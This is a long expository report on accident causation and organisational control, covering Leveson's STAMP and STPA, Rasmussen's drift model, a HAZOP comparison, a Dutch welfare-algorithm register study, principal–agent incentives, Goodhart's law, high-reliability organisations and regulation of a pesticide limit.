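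The loss of the Mars Polar Lander followed the same pattern. Sensors in the spacecraft's legs were meant to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

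Adding a second computer with the same requirements would not have helped, because both would have stopped the engines at the same moment. Redundancy can also introduce faults. Leveson cites the flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control software. All the software problems in the tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

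Reliability still matters, because valves stick and pipes corrode. Leveson counts component failure as one of several causes of accidents, but objects to treating it as the only one.

### Rasmussen's hierarchy

At the English plant, someone had set the blanket rule for faults, and a team had reviewed the plant's hazards without asking what the computer would do. An explanation that covers only the reactor leaves these people out. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, spent decades extending his work from machines to operators, then to managers, and finally to lawmakers. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a hierarchy in which every level helps to control one hazardous process at the bottom.

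| Level | What it sends down | What it gets back from below |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions on the process | Observations and data |

Rasmussen complained that a different academic discipline studies each level and compares it across many industries. Organisation theorists, for instance, study managers in general, whether they run a hospital or a bank. He wanted researchers to follow a single hazard through all the levels, because the levels affect one another and change at different speeds. He noted that a regulator in the United States typically needed six to ten years to write detailed rules for a risk, and by then the technology might have changed. This is an example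 of the delay problem described in the previous section.

### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen's best-known idea explains how a safe system becomes unsafe without anyone deciding to make it so. He pictures daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company goes out of business if work crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. The third separates acceptable performance from loss of control.

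Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move work towards the boundary of safe operation. People also vary how they do a job from day to day, and the variations that save time or money tend to last.

Backup protection can hide this movement. If a plant has several independent defences, breaking one has no visible effect. The safety of one worker's shortcut may then depend on whether someone in another department has taken a different one.

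Rasmussen applies this to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that sailed from Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The causes in his diagram include equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded lorries, excess passengers, the design of the berth, time pressure from operations managers and the crew's working patterns. People in different departments had tried to save money or time, and none of them could see the whole situation. He concludes that if a safety measure had prevented the final mistake, another mistake would very likely have triggered the accident later. Leveson makes the same argument about the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, where the plant had shut off its refrigeration, delayed maintenance and reduced its workforce to cut costs. A similar but less serious leak had occurred the year before.

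Rasmussen draws his evidence for drift from court reports on Bhopal, Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and other disasters. These reports show that drift can precede an accident, but not how often companies under the same pressure stop short of the boundary, because no court investigates those companies. The theory would also be more useful if managers could tell how close they were to the boundary. Rasmussen thought risk analysts could work this out for tightly structured systems such as power plants, but that it was still a research problem for less structured work.

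He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. Widening the safety margin may achieve little, because people adapt to the extra room and use it up. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while they continue. A visible boundary might even be more efficient than a large margin, which people tend to erode in unpredictable ways.

### Leveson's model: constraints, loops and levels

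Leveson built on the upper levels of Rasmussen's hierarchy and extended the control model to include the machinery and its design. She calls the result STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic unit is the constraint, whereas older models used the event.

In STAMP, analysts ask which constraints on behaviour would have kept the system safe and why nothing enforced them. An older model treats an accident as a chain of events in which, for example, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts, and fragments injure someone. Engineers then try to break the chain with a coating or a barrier. A constraint can be as simple as "the power must never be on when the access door is open", and a physical interlock, software, a work rule or an inspector can enforce it. On the space shuttle *Challenger*, a rubber O-ring was supposed to enforce the constraint that hot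 gas must not escape through a joint in the booster rocket. The O-ring failed to contain the gas, and managers had not acted on the erosion that engineers had found after earlier flights.

Each constraint needs a control loop to enforce it. The loops form a control structure, in which each level sets constraints for the one below and receives feedback about whether they hold. Leveson draws two structures, one for developing a system and one for operating it. The two need to exchange information because designers make assumptions about how people will use a product, and actual use can violate those assumptions. For example, engineers designed the first programmable pacemakers on the assumption that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor adjusted the device, but doctors later fitted them in children.

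Leveson classifies accidents by the part of the loop that went wrong.

| Part of the loop | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Nobody has identified the hazard | Pacemaker designers did not consider children |
| Control rule | The rule does not enforce the constraint | The English reactor's computer froze the cooling water |
| Process model | The model no longer matches the process | The Mars lander's software registered a landing in mid-air |
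| Coordination | Two controllers leave a task to each other | At a steelworks, two departments each waited for the other to repair a signal |
| Execution | The command does not reach the process or has no effect | Safety engineers identify a constraint but do not pass it on to the designers |
| Feedback | Information is missing, late or false | At Three Mile Island, an indicator showed the electrical signal to a valve and not its position |

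A single accident can involve most of these. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) examines a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. A protective system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the tower where the plant burns off waste gas. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves. The reactor exploded even though the valves and the protective system had worked as their designers intended. The blast and burning pellets hit two people.

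The operators had turned up the heat when the reactor was already too hot. They thought it was starting too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They had no training in start-up and had followed work instructions written by operators who lacked the necessary experience. The automatic control system was set up for normal running and gave them almost no help.

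Higher up, everyone at the plant believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had shown this for an earlier version of the catalyst, but nobody had repeated them after its composition changed, even though the new version had already caused incidents at other Shell sites. The Dutch regulators relied on companies to find their own shortcomings. In annual inspections, the regulators confirmed that the right procedures existed on paper and made a few spot checks on whether anyone used them.

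The analysis usefully identifies the constraint that whoever changes the catalyst must test it again, which a list of failed parts would not contain. It also has gaps. Leveson says she could only guess at some of the management's reasons because the official investigators had not asked for them.

### Applying the hazard analysis to the reactor

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step procedure for applying it before an accident occurs. The English reactor is simple enough to show all four steps.

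| Step | What the analysts do | Result for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the losses to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them and the matching constraints | Loss: injury to people. Hazard: the reactor exceeds its safe temperature. Constraint: the reactor must stay below that temperature |
| 2 | Draw the control structure | Operators supervise the computer, which sets the catalyst and water flows and receives signals from sensors |
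| 3 | Find control actions that could be unsafe | The computer does not bring the cooling water to its full rate after catalyst has entered the reactor |
| 4 | Explain how each unsafe action could come about | An unrelated alarm freezes the settings, or the water valve sticks |

The first step defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas separate the hazard from outside conditions because engineers can control a release of toxic gas but not the wind that carries it to a town. The constraint is that the hazard must not occur, so in this example the system must not release toxic gas.

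The third step takes most of the work. Analysts ask whether each control action could cause harm if it is missing, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stopped too soon or continued too long. Failing to increase the cooling water, for example, is clearly dangerous once the catalyst is in the reactor, so the analysts add a new constraint: from that point, the computer must bring the water to its full rate and keep it there, whatever other alarm it receives.

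Leveson's constraint for this accident is that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. This constraint alone may not be enough, because water was apparently already flowing slowly when the alarm came. A program could have opened the valves in the right order and still held the flow at a low rate. The software would also have to wait for full water flow before adding catalyst.

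The fourth step considers the operators, who responded to an oil alarm by investigating the oil while the reactor heated up. A further constraint is that any alarm that freezes the controls must also show which flows it has frozen.

Kletz proposed a similar remedy without a new theory. He recommended asking exactly what the computer would do in every abnormal situation, and he blamed blanket instructions, whether given to computers or to people. More careful use of existing methods may therefore be enough.

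### How STPA compares with HAZOP

The existing method at the English plant was a form of hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant's design and asks what would happen with each possible deviation, such as more flow, less flow or flow in the wrong direction. The process industry has used HAZOP for about 60 years.

Leveson's 2026 paper reports a comparison that Jamal and colleagues made in 2022, using a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal system, which has both automatic and human controls. A HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into operation. The team's leaders had decades of experience, independent reviewers checked the work, and the analysis produced 436 recommended actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing factor, which none of the recommended actions covered, was the lack of a function to close a seal gas supply valve whenever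 another unit, the methanator, shut down automatically.

A separate team then applied STPA to the same system. These analysts also had over a decade of experience with their method, but they knew the plant less well and had less than half the people and less than half the time. They could ask questions about the system but received only information from before it started operating, and nobody told them about the fire. They identified the fire's causes and the corrections the plant had eventually made. Both methods found ordinary physical problems such as a blocked valve. STPA was better at finding missing logic in the automation, conflicting commands from different controllers and operators' wrong assumptions about what the automation would do.

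This is good evidence that STPA can find things that an expert HAZOP misses, and that the usual questions about alarms and interlocks aren't always enough, since most of the 436 actions concerned such matters. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better overall, because the comparison covers only one system and one team per method. It also centres on an incident that HAZOP was already known to have missed, so HAZOP could not have done better on that point. A fair test would include plants where STPA was done first and something later went wrong. Leveson gives no total for the STPA team's recommendations, so readers cannot tell how many were unnecessary. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with her, also co-wrote the comparison.

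Leveson's claims for STPA have become more modest. The 2018 handbook mentions many evaluations and says that in all of them STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. By 2026 she writes that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, that most have weaknesses, and that the two methods' costs still need comparing. Some of those weaknesses put STPA at a disadvantage, because the teams using it were often inexperienced.

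### Mapping the governance of a welfare algorithm

STPA came from engineering, but its diagrams can also include councils and courts. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried it on a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. They chose Avola, a program that applies written welfare rules and advises caseworkers on whether a person is eligible. The caseworker makes the final decision.

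The study's eight participants were four city employees, two staff members of the municipal ombudsman and two people from civil society organisations. The researchers drew a first map of the system, mostly from the register. Six of the participants then corrected and extended it in two three-hour workshops, one for city staff and one for the outsiders. The researchers merged the six maps into one control structure and carried out the STPA themselves.

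According to the register, a caseworker makes the decision, citizens can complain, and the city had assessed the effects on fundamental rights. Each was analysed as a control loop to find missing parts. According to the rights assessment, errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, so the city was not measuring them. Complaints went back to the caseworker responsible. If nobody also reviewed them together, a mistake in the program's rules could recur without anyone asking the developer to correct it. An ombudsman investigating a case would find that "legal tests" had taken place, but not what they were.

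De Troya and colleagues describe possible failures rather than observed ones. They found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and neither its developers nor any welfare claimants took part in the study. The study does show that a register can list several safeguards and still leave out the information needed to judge whether they work.

The participants also drew different systems. City staff added the aldermen, the council and the national parliament, while the civil society groups added ways to complain, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. The ombudsman's staff added little. One pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map, and another said that their work required "a completely different way of thinking".

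### Whether a law and a valve are the same kind of thing

Leveson and Thomas interpret "control" broadly enough to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance, courts, culture and individual self-interest. If everything that affects behaviour is a control, then attributing an accident to inadequate control explains little.

Leveson's model distinguishes between things that this list groups together. In her diagrams, a valve is an actuator, which carries out a controller's command, and a law is a constraint that a legislature passes down to the levels below, so neither is a controller. It is more informative to compare the reactor's computer with a safety inspectorate, because each needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe and a model of the process.

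The Dutch inspectors at Moerdijk had a goal and could act against a company that broke the rules. But they mainly observed documents, so their understanding of the plant depended largely on its paperwork. The common vocabulary is useful here to the extent that it identifies what was missing, whereas saying that regulation was weak does not. Even with heavier fines, the inspectors would not have learned that the catalyst had changed.

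Leveson's model explains less about why a company complies. Unlike a valve, a company can look for the cheapest way to satisfy a law or try to have it changed. Leveson's diagram lists lobbying as feedback to the legislature, next to accident reports. Lobbying carries information, but it is also an attempt to change the legislature's goals, so the company is acting on its supposed controller. Rasmussen's study of shipping accidents found this kind of influence. Shipowners put pressure on the societies that certify their vessels, and in the weak market of the 1980s, competition stopped insurers and national authorities from acting as a check on shipowners.

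Rasmussen asked whether decision-makers are committed to safety, a question that does not arise for a technical controller such as a thermostat. An analyst can use Leveson's four conditions to determine whether a regulator is able to enforce a constraint, but not whether it wants to or has the right to.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that the analyst has too much freedom. Leveson and Thomas themselves call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and recommend drawing its boundary around whatever the designers can partly control. A company that follows this advice may leave its regulator, or its own shareholders' demands, outside the diagram. The six different maps of Avola suggest that the analyst's freedom is a real problem.

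Leveson replies that event chains are worse in this respect. After an airliner crashed near Cali in Colombia in 1995, investigators knew that a pilot had typed "R" for a radio beacon when he needed "ROZO", and that the aircraft had turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the typing error, including pilot haste, inconsistent charts and missing international standards. Each fully explains the error, and which one is chosen as "the cause" depends more on the investigator than on the crash. A control structure can include all seven, which is a good reason to prefer it. Analysts must still decide how much weight to give each one, and Leveson accepts that such judgements are often subjective.

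Hindsight is a harder problem, because after any accident somebody can name a constraint that would have prevented it. If "inadequate control" means only that such a constraint was missing, no accident could count against the theory. Analysts who follow Leveson try to limit hindsight by asking what people knew at the time and why their actions made sense to them, as she does for the Moerdijk operators. This makes the analysis fairer, but only predictions can test the theory, so the fertiliser study matters more than reinterpretations of past disasters, however many there are.

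STPA also needs trained analysts and a model of the whole organisation, and the work grows with every controller and every action. Leveson says it costs less than other standard methods once people have learned it, and the fertiliser team was smaller and took less time, which supports her claim. But a chemical plant already employs people who know HAZOP, and it would have to pay for STPA training before it saved any money.

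The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel disagrees more fundamentally with safety engineering. He uses the term Safety-I for the view that safety means having as few things as possible go wrong. People who hold this view study accidents, so if an operation fails once in 10,000 times, they learn nothing from the other 9,999. His alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. Hollnagel argues that success and failure both come from the adjustments people constantly make to their work in situations the procedures did not foresee. These adjustments usually keep the system running, so a rule that forbids them to prevent a rare failure may do more harm than good. Rasmussen similarly observed that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, and that civil servants who want to strike without stopping work do so by following the rules exactly.

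Leveson replied in 2020 with an essay on what she calls Safety-III. She denies that safety engineers ever worked the way Hollnagel describes, since they have long analysed hazards before any accident and designed systems to operate safely. She also warns that past success can mislead, because a shortcut may work many times before it causes a disaster. In her view, relying on operators to adapt leaves them to compensate for bad design.

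Moerdijk supports her last point. The operators there adapted by heating a reactor that seemed slow, and they made matters worse because they had the wrong model of what was happening inside it. But Hollnagel's concern applies to badly written constraints. "When a fault occurs, change nothing" forbids the adjustment that would have saved the English reactor, whereas operators told to "keep the reactor below its safe temperature" can choose how to do it.

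## Control inside organisations

A company that tells its operators to keep a reactor's temperature below a safe limit, and lets them choose how, gains their judgement but gives up some knowledge of what they are doing. The operators' aims only partly match the company's, and they have private information about the work or their own effort that their managers cannot see.

### Output, behaviour and shared norms

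William Ouchi, a management scholar, spent two years with the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from 3,000 manufacturers, while its warehouse had about 1,400 employees. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) attributes the difference in staffing to how each group was controlled. Buyers asked several manufacturers for quotations and relied mostly on competition between them as a check. Warehouse foremen had to watch people work and compare what they saw with a rule.

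The comparison is weaker than it looks because moving boxes takes more people than ordering them, and managers made up a slightly larger share of the staff in purchasing (3 of 22) than in the warehouse (about 150 of 1,400).

Ouchi's more lasting contribution was to ask whether managers can measure the output of the work, and whether they understand how the work produces its results well enough to write rules for it.

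| | Managers understand how the work produces results | Managers do not understand this |
|---|---|---|
| **They can measure output** | Control by output or behaviour: ground controller for the Apollo Moon missions | Control by output: buyer for a fashion boutique |
| **They cannot measure output** | Control by behaviour: technician who sterilises surgical instruments | Control by shared norms: scientist in a corporate research laboratory |

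No one can write rules for good taste in dresses, but a boutique owner can judge buyers by how many dresses they have to mark down. In the Apollo programme, hundreds of controllers monitored every step. Managers could have judged the work solely by whether the capsule returned, but even one failure would have been too serious.

Ouchi's own example is a tin-can factory, which is an odd choice because cans are easy to count and test. This report uses a sterilising technician instead. A surgeon cannot see whether a scalpel is sterile, but a technician who has run the steriliser correctly has good reason to think it is.

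The research laboratory is the hardest case, because a discovery may take up to fifty years to be appreciated and there are no rules for making one. The company therefore hires people whose long training has given them the values of science, and reinforces those values through seminars, conferences and publication. Ouchi calls a group controlled in this way a clan. He thought clans needed stable membership, because newcomers take years to learn unwritten rules.

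In his account, an organisation needs either precise measures of its employees' work or employees who share its aims. If it has neither and relies on imprecise measures anyway, it is likely to reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior".

In a 1975 study of employees at five levels of hierarchy, Ouchi and Maguire found that managers used output measures when they needed to show others legitimate evidence of performance, and supervised behaviour when they knew how the work produced its results. A manager who has to justify a department to head office may therefore want numbers even for work that is hard to measure well.

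### The principal–agent problem

Economists study the same difficulty as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out but has their own aims and information. Examples include a shareholder and a chief executive, or a regulator and a company.

In the standard model, the principal sees only a result that depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on luck. Paying for the result encourages effort, but it also makes the agent's income depend on luck, and a cautious agent wants compensation for that. The best rate of bonus is

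α = B′ / (1 + r·c·σ²)

where B′ is what a little more effort is worth to the principal, r is the agent's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome, and σ² is the variance that luck adds to the measure. With a perfect measure, σ² is zero and the agent should receive the full value of the extra effort. On this reasoning, employers with good measures should pay large bonuses.

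Many organisations pay fixed wages instead of tying pay to performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, suggest this is because most agents have more than one task.

A hypothetical plant manager earns a fixed salary and is content to work 40 hours a week, dividing the time as the company wishes. Working n hours beyond 40 feels to the manager like losing £2n². Each week, p hours on production bring a profit of £(1,000p − 10p²), and m hours on maintenance preserve £(800m − 20m²) of the machines' value. The company measures the profit but not the condition of the machines.

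The best division of a manager's 40 hours is 30 on production and 10 on maintenance, because one more hour is then worth £400 in either task. The company then adds a bonus of 20 per cent of the production profit. Moving an hour from maintenance to production earns the manager money at no extra effort, so the manager moves all ten. The manager also works five extra hours, stopping when the bonus for another hour is no longer worth the effort.

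| | Fixed salary | Salary plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on production | 30 | 45 |
| Hours on maintenance | 10 | 0 |
| Production profit (measured) | £21,000 | £24,750 |
| Machine value preserved (not measured) | £6,000 | £0 |
| Total, before pay | £27,000 | £24,750 |

The measured figure rises by 18 per cent while the total falls by 8 per cent. Luck does not affect the result and the company measures profit perfectly, so measuring profit more accurately would not help.

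Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus for this kind of case. If the principal can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, it is

α = B₁ − s·B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each unit of measured work gained. At the plant, B₁ and B₂ are both £400 and s is 1, so the best bonus is zero. If the two tasks helped each other, s would be negative and the bonus should be larger than for production alone.

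In the example, even a 1 per cent bonus would lead the manager to spend no hours on maintenance, because the manager does not otherwise care how the time is divided. A manager who took pride in the machines would resist a small bonus, though perhaps not a large one. The model therefore predicts which way effort will move, but how much moves depends on motives that an employer may not know.

The company could also split the job, giving production to one manager on a bonus and maintenance to another on a salary, though the production manager might still run the machines too hard. It could instead make the manager the owner, who would then bear the cost of neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, which at the time owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest of any extra revenue,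 whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. This fits the theory, although chains may have other reasons for choosing which restaurants to franchise.

### When a measure becomes a lever

The plant's profit was a reasonable sign of how well the manager was running it until the bonus was introduced. Profit then rose because the manager was letting the machines decay. This is an example of what is now called Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control.

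In a simple engineering loop, a thermometer gives the same reading whether or not anyone acts on it. When a figure determines someone's pay, it influences their behaviour as well as providing a measurement, and they have a reason to change the figure without changing what it is supposed to measure.

This can happen even when the figure is true, as it was at the plant. People can also falsify the figure. In 1989, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom, a geography teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. An audit could catch that kind of cheating but would find nothing wrong with the plant's accounts.

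Robert Simons of Harvard Business School, in *Levers of Control* (1995), advised managers not to rely on targets alone. He distinguished four levers:

- Beliefs systems communicate what the organisation values.
- Boundary systems forbid certain actions.
- Diagnostic control systems compare results with targets and report deviations, much as a thermostat does.
- Interactive control systems are those that senior managers regularly discuss with subordinates in person, in order to question the strategy itself.

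At the plant, the manager's bonus is tied to a diagnostic system. An interactive system would be more likely to reveal the neglected machines, because the manager would have to explain how the plant made its profit.

### Five things a principal can change

The mathematical "theory of control in organizations", developed in Moscow by Dmitry Novikov and colleagues, provides a more formal classification. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) classifies control by the part of the organisation that the principal changes.

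| Type of control | What the principal changes | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Who takes part | Hire a manager who used to be a maintenance engineer |
| Structure | How the participants are organised | Make the maintenance crew report to head office |
| Institutional | What people may do, and the norms they follow | Require ten hours of maintenance a week |
| Motivational | What people gain or lose | Pay a bonus |
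| Informational | What people know or believe when they decide | Show the manager how often neglected machines fail |

Ouchi's shared norms fall into more than one category of control. A laboratory uses staff control when it hires people for their values, but teaching those values is closer to institutional control.

The scheme can be used to compare a prohibition with a payment. Suppose the company finds a way to check maintenance hours and keeps the 20 per cent bonus. If it requires ten hours of maintenance, the manager will add 40 hours of production, and the total value will rise to £30,000, more than under either earlier arrangement. Counting the extra effort, the manager is £300 a week worse off than with the bonus alone. The company could therefore pay £300 for the maintenance instead of requiring it. Novikov finds that prohibition is at least as efficient if enforcing it costs no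 more than such a payment. In either case, the company must be able to see the maintenance. Novikov acknowledges that his school assumes a well-informed principal more often than Western economists do.

Novikov calls institutional control the harshest type and informational control the softest, with motivational control in between. But informational control can involve deception, such as convincing people that they have a competitor who does not exist. The false belief can last as long as the results they observe match what they expected. This makes deception harder for employees to object to than a rule or a bonus, which they can see.

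### Perrow's dilemma of authority

Even if every employee shared the organisation's aims, someone would still have to decide who gives the orders in an emergency. Perrow argued that for some systems this question has no good answer. His argument has four premises.

1. Tight coupling leaves people no time to confer. They must carry out rehearsed responses immediately and in the right order, which calls for central command.
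2. Interactive complexity defeats rehearsed responses. People close to the equipment must work out what is happening, which calls for local discretion.
3. An organisation cannot demand unquestioning obedience and independent judgement from the same people at the same time.
4. Some systems, such as nuclear power plants, are both tightly coupled and interactively complex.

If all four are true, no distribution of authority suits those systems.

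The dilemma does not arise where only one of the properties is present. Perrow gives a dam and a university as examples. When part of a dam fails, the damage spreads but is easy to understand, so central command works. A university is complex, but it has enough slack for its departments to sort out most problems themselves.

### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to manage such systems without disasters. They chose American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian electricity company. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes their observations on the carriers, which bear most directly on Perrow's third premise.

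A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations the researchers saw people of different ranks work together almost as equals. The lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority and the duty to halt operations immediately on seeing a danger. Superiors might review the decision, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong. Officers from many units planned the next day's flying by arguing and negotiating, and a senior officer settled the matter only in the rare case of deadlock. One officer compared these arrangements, which changed with the task, to overlays on the formal organisation.

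Central command and local discretion can therefore coexist if they apply to different decisions or different moments. The sailor's discretion, however, covered only one prepared action, stopping, which usually makes things safer on a flight deck. At Three Mile Island, the reactor had already shut down when the operators made their mistake, but its core still needed cooling, so they also had to diagnose the problem.

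The carriers also relied heavily on redundancy. A landing aircraft catches a cable, and crews in separate compartments must set four arresting-gear engines by hand for the weight and speed of each aircraft. As many as a dozen people might listen to the settings over the radio. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft.

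This record is less informative about the *Enterprise* than it appears. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, a rate that Rochlin and colleagues put at about one in a million. At that rate, a ship that made a million settings would have a 37 per cent chance of making no serious errors. The *Enterprise* may therefore have been an average carrier, although an average of one error in a million is remarkable for such work.

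The crews achieved this despite a turnover of almost 100 per cent every forty months. Ouchi's theory suggests that shared norms would disappear under those conditions. Rochlin and colleagues found that long-serving petty officers carried the norms from ship to ship, and that nearly everyone on board was teaching someone else. The norms were shared across the Navy, whose membership was more stable than any one ship's.

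Reliability also took time and money. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish it during a difficult exercise at sea. They succeeded, but the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The same kind of cost pressure causes the drift towards the boundary of safe operation that Rasmussen described.

### Air traffic control

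Air traffic controllers achieve reliability differently. Rochlin and colleagues noted that controllers have long training and low turnover, and deliberately stay far from the limits of safety, for example by keeping aircraft five miles apart. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in 1991 that authority also shifted when traffic was heavy. Colleagues and supervisors gathered around a busy controller to watch for trouble, and offered suggestions more than orders.

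More recent accounts are less favourable. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* (2024) reports a gap between theory and practice in air traffic control. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA (2025), warns that pressure to cut costs, sometimes from regulations, conflicts with the extra training, auditing and staffing that reliability requires.

### Perrow's and Sagan's replies

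Perrow wrote in 1984 that better organisation and technology had reduced both complexity and coupling in air traffic control. If so, air traffic control's good record shows that designers can sometimes remove the dilemma, as Dulac and colleagues also argued against him. It does not show that an organisation can manage a system that is both highly complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow also stressed that system accidents are rare even in dangerous systems, so a few decades without one are weak evidence against his theory. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test. In a later essay in *The Montreal Review*, he defines a normal accident as one that happens although everyone tries very hard to play safe, and says that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima qualifies. This leaves few events that could test the theory, because it is consistent with long safe periods and excludes accidents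 caused by negligence.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which suggested high reliability, but he found a series of dangerous near misses. He later argued that, besides adding complexity, redundancy can make a system less safe because people who know that others are checking may check less carefully, and managers who feel protected may run the system faster.

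The evidence from the carriers supports some of this. Rochlin and colleagues observed that carrying fewer aircraft would have reduced many of the dangers on deck, but the Navy wanted as many as the ship could operate. They found no sign that the many listeners made one another careless. However, the Navy kept no record of errors in settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody could tell how often only the last check caught an error.

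The research also covered only part of each organisation. Karlene Roberts, one of the original researchers, acknowledges in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units the team studied did not necessarily represent the whole. Flight operations are only one of an aircraft carrier's tasks, which also include navigation and weapons handling.

The habit of speaking up can fail even in the same navy. In February 2001, the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), reports that the sonar operator and another technician did not question their captain's actions, although their jobs required them to. According to the article, the culture of reliability on board had broken down within hours.

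In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), Perrow proposed changing the system rather than its culture, by dividing complex, tightly coupled systems into units joined by monitored links and accepting the loss of efficiency. If a system could not be divided this way and its failure could be catastrophic, as with existing nuclear plants, he thought society should abandon it. Managers who depend on a plant for their living are unlikely to decide to abandon it, so the decision usually falls to legislators and regulators.

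## Control by law, regulation and accountability

A parliament that wants chemical plants to be safe passes a law and relies on other bodies to find out what companies are doing and make them change. It does not run the plants, choose their managers or set bonuses itself. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin divide this work into setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) describes the standards as regulation "in the books" and the other two parts as regulation in practice.

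The scheme comes from cybernetics, where control means keeping a system within a preferred set of its possible states. Black (2002), in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, explains that on this view control requires all three parts, which in a thermostat are the set point, the sensor and the switch.

A thermostat holds a target, detects departures from it and corrects them, but most governments divide these three functions between organisations. According to Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, legislatures usually write the rules, departments, agencies and private bodies monitor compliance, and only the courts can impose formal penalties. American agencies are unusual in often having all three powers. Dividing the powers protects companies from an agency that makes the rules, investigates breaches and judges them. However, control can then fail between organisations even when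 each is competent.

### A pesticide limit, from Brussels to the tap

In 1980 a European directive limited pesticides in drinking water to 0.1 parts per billion, about one gram in four Olympic swimming pools. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) describes how each of the three parts failed in turn in Britain's handling of this limit.

The pesticide standard replaced a duty to supply "wholesome" water, which the law did not define and no laboratory could test for. The new limit was easy to test, but it was a stand-in for zero, not an estimate of the harmful dose. The British government's scientific advisers thought that most breaches posed no danger to health, and ministers campaigned several times, without success, for separate and generally higher limits for each pesticide. A standard can therefore fail because it is too vague to check, or because its precise limit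 does not reflect the risk it is meant to control.

There was also too little monitoring to show whether water met the directive's limit. Officials at first assumed that it did, which spared them extensive monitoring. Research in the early 1980s found many breaches, especially in England. Few other member states monitored their water at all, and some took years to answer the European Commission's requests for data.

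Nobody changed the suppliers' behaviour once the breaches were known. Ministers formally advised them that they could ignore the European limit as long as they met the government's own health-based limits.

When the government privatised water supply in England and Wales in 1989, new rules required companies to monitor pesticides, disclose the results and submit plans for dealing with contamination. By 2001 the companies had spent about £2 billion on compliance and generally met the pesticide limit. They had little reason to resist, because the price rules let them pass the whole cost on to customers, who could not switch to another supplier.

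The case shows that a standard can exist for a long time without control. Even a regulator that succeeds in all three tasks can enforce a poor rule, so the case does not establish that the limit was worth £2 billion.

Black objects that under the cybernetic definition an arrangement counts as regulation only if it works, so nobody could call it regulation before checking that it did. The definition also includes customs and cultures that nobody designed. She instead defines regulation as a sustained and focused attempt to alter other people's behaviour, according to defined standards or purposes, in order to produce a broadly identified outcome. By her definition, the directive was regulation from the start, though it was ineffective in Britain. The two definitions are compatible if "regulation" means the attempt and "control" means its success.

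### Accountability and control

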